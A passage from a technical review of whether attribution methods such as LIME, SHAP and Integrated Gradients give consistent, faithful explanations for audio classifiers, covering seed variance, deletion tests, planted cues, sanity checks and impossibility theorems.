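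| Plant redundant cues | The number of cues matters little | Agreement falls as cues are added | The number of cues matters little if masks are plentiful | Each run may peak at a different cue |
| Delete model A's top segments from model B's input | Neither output falls more than after random deletions | Neither output falls much | Neither output falls more than after random deletions, if the fill is new | A's output falls much further than B's |

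Researchers have run the first five tests on audio, though rarely on the same models. The last two appear to be missing.

| Test | Run on audio? |
|---|---|
| Rerun on one fixed model | Yes, by Mishra and colleagues and Haunschmid and colleagues |
| Use more samples | Yes, by the same two groups and Praher and colleagues |
| Change the fill | Yes, by several groups, including García-Peguinho and colleagues |
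| Add faint noise | Yes, by Brüsch and colleagues and Frehr and colleagues |
| Retrain with a new seed | Yes, by Shen and colleagues |
| Plant redundant cues | Apparently not, although several groups have planted a single cue |
| Delete A's top segments from B's input | Apparently not, although Kelly and Chockler came close |

The fourth test should use natural noise. Kitłowski and colleagues searched for changes to the audio that would alter the Grad-CAM and LRP maps of two detectors of AI-generated audio without altering the predictions. They found such changes, but random noise of the same loudness might hardly ever have this effect.

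### Splitting the variance

One experiment can combine the tests on reruns, noise and seeds. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier with nine seeds, gives each model four copies of a recording with fresh faint noise, and runs LIME five times on each copy. For one segment, the score from model $m$, copy $k$ and run $r$ is

$$\phi_{mkr} = \mu + S_m + I_{mk} + E_{mkr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $S_m$ the effect of the training seed, $I_{mk}$ the effect of the added noise and $E_{mkr}$ the sampling error. Their variances are $\sigma_S^2$, $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. Averages over a few runs still contain some sampling error, so the researcher has to subtract it:

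- The variance between runs on the same copy is $\sigma_E^2$.
- The variance between the averages of a model's four copies is $\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2/5$.
- The variance between the averages of the nine models is $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_I^2/4 + \sigma_E^2/20$.

With invented values of 10, 5 and 8.25 for these three variances, $\sigma_E^2$ is 10, $\sigma_I^2$ is $5 - 2 = 3$, and $\sigma_S^2$ is $8.25 - 0.75 - 0.5 = 7$.

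| Source (invented numbers) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10 | 50% |
| Input noise | 3 | 15% |
| Training seed | 7 | 35% |

A researcher who ran LIME once per model, each time on a different noisy copy, would see a variance of about 20 and might blame all of it on the models. Using four times as many masks would cut the variance from sampling to 2.5 and raise the seed's share of the total to 56%, even though the models had not changed.

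A variance of 20 is large or small relative to how much the segments truly differ. If their average scores also have a variance of 20, two independent measurements have a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to an inter-seed agreement (ISA) of about 0.44. Before making the split, the researcher should subtract each map's average score, because shifting all segments equally does not change their ranking.

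Nine models give only a rough estimate of how much variance comes from the training seed. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval around a variance of 8.25 runs from about 3.8 to 30. Pooling many segments narrows this interval only to the extent that the differences between models are independent across segments. More recordings also do not replace more training runs. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares attribution methods on models that estimate the direction of a person's gaze. In one comparison, the uncertainty from five training seeds was about six times the uncertainty from the sample of images (0.58 against 0.10 degrees). With three seeds, one difference between methods had looked reliable when the images were resampled, but it disappeared with five seeds.

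The shares of variance also depend on what the researcher measures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) splits the variance of scores for automatically written descriptions of features inside language models. For one small model, the choice of corpus accounted for 60% of the variance in one score and 24% in another. The split for ISA could therefore differ considerably from the one for raw attribution scores. No audio study appears to have published the full three-way split.

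Even if the split is precise, a large seed part could mean that the models rely on different evidence, that they respond differently to the fill, or that tiny differences between them reorder segments with nearly equal effects.

### Deleting one model's evidence from another's input

The cross-model deletion test helps distinguish a real difference between two models from a bad ranking by the attribution method. An analyst finds model A's top segments, deletes them from the recording and runs both A and B on the edited version. Both models receive the same sound, so the attribution method cannot cause a difference between their responses. If the method ranked the segments badly, the deletion misses the evidence that each model uses. If the ranking was good and the models rely on the same evidence, both outputs fall. A's output should fall much further than B's only if the models themselves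 differ.

The next table illustrates possible results with invented numbers. Each number is the drop in the class score as a percentage of the drop when the whole recording is deleted, so that models with different logit scales can be compared.

| Situation | A's top segments deleted, effect on A | A's top segments deleted, effect on B | Random segments deleted, effect on either |
|---|---|---|---|
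| The scores are mostly error | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Same evidence, imperfect ranking | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Different evidence, good ranking | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Plenty of spare evidence | 3 | 3 | 2 |

ISA could be low in all four situations. If $D_A$, $D_B$ and $D_R$ are the three falls, the share of A's evidence that also matters to B is

$$T = \frac{D_B - D_R}{D_A - D_R}$$

$T$ is 1 when the models rely on the same evidence and 0 when they rely on different evidence. If A's own output falls no further than it does after random deletions, the denominator is close to zero and $T$ is meaningless.

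The random segments should be as long and as loud as the chosen ones, since deleting loud speech usually lowers the output more. The deletion test should also fill the deleted segments with something other than what the attribution method uses for masking. If silence lowers A's output but not B's, a method that masks with silence will pick the segments where this happens, and replacing them with silence would make the models look more different than they are.

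When redundant evidence hides the effect of deleting segments, the analyst can instead keep only A's top segments. If each copy of the evidence is enough alone, both models should still give the right answer. For the nine speech models, the deletion test would need nine altered versions of each recording and nine runs on each version, or 81 runs per recording. For the roughly 2,400 test recordings in the gender task, that is about 195,000 runs, about as many as LIME would need to explain 50 recordings with 3,900 masks each.

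Kelly and Chockler tested classifiers by keeping evidence instead of deleting it, giving each one only the frequencies that their tool, FreqReX, had found sufficient for another. Three of their fake-speech detectors were fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0. On one dataset, the first detector's frequencies were also sufficient for the second 86% of the time, but the second's were sufficient for the first only 19% of the time. The gap was wider between two emotion classifiers, at 79% in one direction and 1.6% in the other.

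Such lopsided results suggest that acceptance depends partly on how the receiving model classifies sparse, unnatural sounds. A detector that labels almost anything faint as real speech will accept most signals from real recordings, whatever they contain. Testing random sets with the same number of frequencies would show how much of the acceptance comes from this bias.

Another of Kelly and Chockler's results points to redundancy. When the second detector's signal also had to contain everything necessary for its decision, the first detector accepted it 86% of the time instead of 19%. The detectors may therefore rely on overlapping evidence, with the tool picking different sufficient parts of it for each detector. However, a fuller signal is also closer to normal speech, which could explain the increase too. Kelly and Chockler suggest that the random seed or the split of the training data may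 explain why some models behaved unusually, but they did not vary either one separately.

### Recordings with a known answer

Researchers can check attribution scores directly when they know where the evidence is in a recording. Bolaños and colleagues did this for three models, using recordings with known event times. The first model, built on wav2vec 2.0 features, detected the word "little" in read speech. The second, AST, was tested on speech, music and dog sounds. The third counted bass-drum kicks in artificial sequences of ten drum hits.

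The study divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments and used 3,000 masks, each hiding 20% to 40% of the sound in blocks of one, three or five segments. It then fitted three kinds of simple model to the results: a linear regression as in LIME, a version of Kernel SHAP, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture interactions between segments. It measured success by the AUC, the probability that a segment inside the event scores higher than one outside it, which is 0.5 for random scores.

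For the keyword, the average AUC was almost 1 with all three methods. The random forest was the best for every dataset, which suggests that segments interact in ways a linear fit misses. The results for drums were lower at first because the annotations included the quiet end of each kick. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method's AUC came close to 1 and the order of the methods stayed the same.

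Perturbation methods can therefore find a word in a speech recording very accurately, which is difficult to reconcile with a general failure of these methods on audio. But the study trained one model per task and explained only 44 to 71 recordings in each dataset, all correctly classified, so it does not measure agreement between training runs. An AUC of 1 does not even guarantee a high ISA. Suppose the word fills 3 of 100 segments and two models both rank those three highest. Each top 20% also contains 17 other segments, and if their order is arbitrary, the ISA is

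$$\frac{3 + 17 \times 17/97}{20} \approx 0.30$$

Bolaños and colleagues also planted a false cue by adding coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech. A model trained on the altered recordings relied on the coughs, and the explanations located them with an AUC of 0.92.

#### A planted cue and ten training runs

Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, combined a planted cue with retraining. They trained networks to tell guitar music from piano music, using data in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. The networks were 99.9% accurate on new music of the same kind. Accuracy fell to 12.6% when the drums accompanied the piano instead, so the networks had learned to rely on the drums.

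The researchers separated each clip into instruments and applied LIME to every possible combination of them, so there was no sampling error. When a network mistook a piano clip for guitar, drums had the highest score in 99.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the separation method. These percentages are averages over ten training runs. When strings were added to the task, the range was 99.4% to 99.9%.

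Retrained audio models can therefore agree almost perfectly, but this experiment removed several possible causes of disagreement at once. One cue decided the answer, the masks removed all of it, and there were only a few instruments to rank. To find out which of these conditions mattered, a researcher would have to change them one at a time, for example by cutting each instrument into short segments.

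#### Planting more than one cue

The drum sequences of Bolaños and colleagues would need only a new label to become a test of redundancy. They contain up to five kicks, but a model that counts the kicks needs every one. If the task were to say whether there is any kick at all, each kick beyond the first would be redundant. With masks that keep 70% of the segments, the formulas for interchangeable cues predict these scores for each kick:

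| Kicks in the recording | Feature ablation | Linear regression on random masks | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.20 |

A researcher could train nine models to detect a kick and nine to count kicks, then compare how well the attributions agree within each group on the same recordings. If redundancy is responsible, agreement should fall as the number of kicks rises in the detection task and stay about the same in the counting task. If noisy gradients are responsible, the number of kicks should matter little in either task. These predictions assume that the detection models' output saturates, so the researcher should first check that a second kick barely raises their scores.

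#### Speech hidden in one of ten channels

In *ChaosMining*, Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) built ten-channel recordings with a spoken command in the first channel and either random noise or rainforest sounds in the other nine. They trained models from scratch to recognise the command, then added up the absolute attribution scores in each channel and checked how strongly the totals pointed to the speech channel. The table gives the results with rainforest sounds. Random attribution scores would give about 0.1.

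| Model | Accuracy | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 63% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| LSTM | 76% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 83% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Transformer | 26% | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Integrated Gradients came last with every model, although it was generally the most reliable method in the speech experiment by Shen and colleagues. Shi and colleagues suspect that the baseline of zeros, or the unnatural inputs along the straight path from it, caused the poor result. The way they combined the scores may also have contributed, because errors in absolute scores cannot cancel. Integrated Gradients multiplies these errors by the size of the input, so nine loud but irrelevant channels can have a large total score.

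Saliency's success counts against the idea that raw gradients on audio are mostly noise, at least for choosing between whole channels. The test provides little evidence about timing, because the speech was always in the same channel. Shi and colleagues tried moving it between channels, but none of the models learned the task. They also made only one channel relevant, so the only redundancy was repetition within the speech.

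#### Removing bands of frequencies

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, from January 2026, tests explanations of a model that detects faults from sound in 14 types of machine. It divides the spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 hertz, sets one band at a time to zero, and measures how much the model's anomaly score changes. A faithful method should give the most relevance to the bands whose removal changes the score most.

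The average rank correlation was 0.884 for occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for Integrated Gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM varied most, from −0.25 for a toy train to 0.92 for a toy car. Each band covers a fifth of the spectrogram, so independent errors in single cells should largely cancel. The lower correlations for gradient methods therefore suggest that they measure something other than the effect of removing a band.

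The comparison favours occlusion, as the paper acknowledges, because occlusion also masks parts of the spectrogram. It is also unclear which model supplied the reference. One description says the model was retrained without each band, but the formula only compares outputs before and after masking. A retrained model can learn to use other frequencies, so the two versions could rank the bands differently. The test did not vary the training seed.

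### Tests that share the method's fill

Occlusion's advantage reflects a wider problem with deletion tests. If a deletion test removes one segment and uses the same fill as feature ablation, both measure the same drop in output. They must therefore agree, even if the drop comes from the fill rather than the missing audio.

Suppose that losing the evidence in segment 1 would lower the output by 1.0, and losing the evidence in segment 2 would lower it by 0.5. Replacing segment 2 with silence lowers the output by an extra 0.8 because it creates an abrupt edge there. Replacing the segments with noise causes extra drops of 0.2 for segment 1 and 0.1 for segment 2.

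| Invented numbers | Segment 1 | Segment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the evidence alone | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Measured with silence | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Measured with noise | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Feature ablation with silence wrongly ranks segment 2 first, and a deletion test with silence confirms the ranking because it uses the same fill. A deletion test with noise would reveal the conflict. The test is only partly circular for LIME and Shapley values, because they average over many masks, but they still have an advantage when the test uses the same fill as they do.

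*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods for images depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels in the test. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses networks with hand-set weights, so the relevant pixels are known. It finds that deletion and insertion tests can rank methods wrongly when the network also responds to the unfamiliar inputs that masking creates. On audio, Bolaños and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP was the best method for drums in a deletion test but the worst when judged against the known times of the kicks.

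An analyst can reduce the problem by computing scores with one fill and testing them with another, then swapping the two. Retraining is more thorough. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes removing the top-scored features from every training and test example and training a new model on what remains. The new model learns to treat the fill as uninformative. If its accuracy falls, the removed features contained information that the rest of the input lacked.

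If accuracy does not fall when a new model is trained without the top-scored features, either the method chose unimportant features or the same information survives elsewhere. The second possibility makes the procedure a useful test of redundancy in speech. If a new model could still recognise speakers' gender after losing any 20% of each recording, random or top-scored, the recordings would clearly contain redundant evidence, though the original model might not have used all of it. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) applied the procedure to audio to check its own attribution method, L-MAC.

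### Randomising the weights

A method can pass every repeatability test and still reveal nothing about the model. A method that returned the loudness of each segment without using the model would have an ISA of 1 across any number of training runs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about images with an edge detector, which uses no model but produces outlines that resemble some attribution maps.

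"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The network gradually loses everything it has learned, so its attribution maps should change. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, hardly changed.

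As the researchers randomised more blocks of layers, they compared the new Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps with the originals. The rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs of the scores, but stayed much higher when they used absolute values. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. Both methods multiply by the input, so its shape remains in the map even when the gradients become meaningless. In a second check, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, and the shape of the input again remained visible in both methods' maps.

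On a waveform, the same multiplication would preserve the loudness pattern. Shen and colleagues did not run this check, but their nine models would make it easy. The analyst would compare each trained model's scores with those of a copy whose transformer has random weights. If two trained models had an ISA of 0.50 and a trained and a randomised model had 0.40 (invented figures), the agreement due to training would be only

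$$\frac{0.50 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.17$$

on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

Researchers have run weight randomisation on audio at least twice. L-MAC's maps broke down as its developers randomised the classifier's layers. Haunschmid and colleagues applied their instrument-based version of LIME to ten untrained networks and found no systematic explanations.

Sarpong and Commey point out that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can respond to the weights and still give useless scores. Failing it doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for other reasons, and cites evidence that the result depends on the model and the task.

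### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises mathematical doubts about attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

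The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a little from its present value. Take a model with a single input, a baseline of 0 and the present value $x = 1$. Completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, the change from the baseline. Now compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

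$f$ and $g$ are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 1$, so both get a score of 1. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the score which model is present, even though a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour, provided that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of possible models is rich enough. ReLU networks of moderate size are. For any rule that decides between the two behaviours from the feature's score,

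$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both are worst cases over all models in the class. A coin toss does equally well.

The worst case includes models that no training procedure would produce, so the theorem does not prove that Integrated Gradients fails on a particular speech classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, using ten random seeds for each of several tabular and image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output would rise with a feature and whether it was sensitive to that feature at all. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tables, but every method was close to guessing for single pixels. They did not test audio, but a similar result would not be surprising, because a waveform sample, like a pixel, is one of many correlated values.

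The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which correctly describes sufficiently small changes, or feature ablation, which lacks completeness. It also does not apply to the total effect of replacing the whole input with the baseline, which complete scores describe correctly. Nor does it address whether scores agree between training runs. Two models can have identical scores and behave differently near the recording, or have different scores and behave identically there. ISA for Integrated Gradients is therefore weak evidence of whether two models respond alike to small changes in a recording.

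The negative result of You and colleagues holds even for very simple functions, and they addressed it by scoring groups of features. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, an engineer who suspects that a speech classifier relies on background hum could add hum at several levels to many recordings, remove it from others, and measure how the class score changes.
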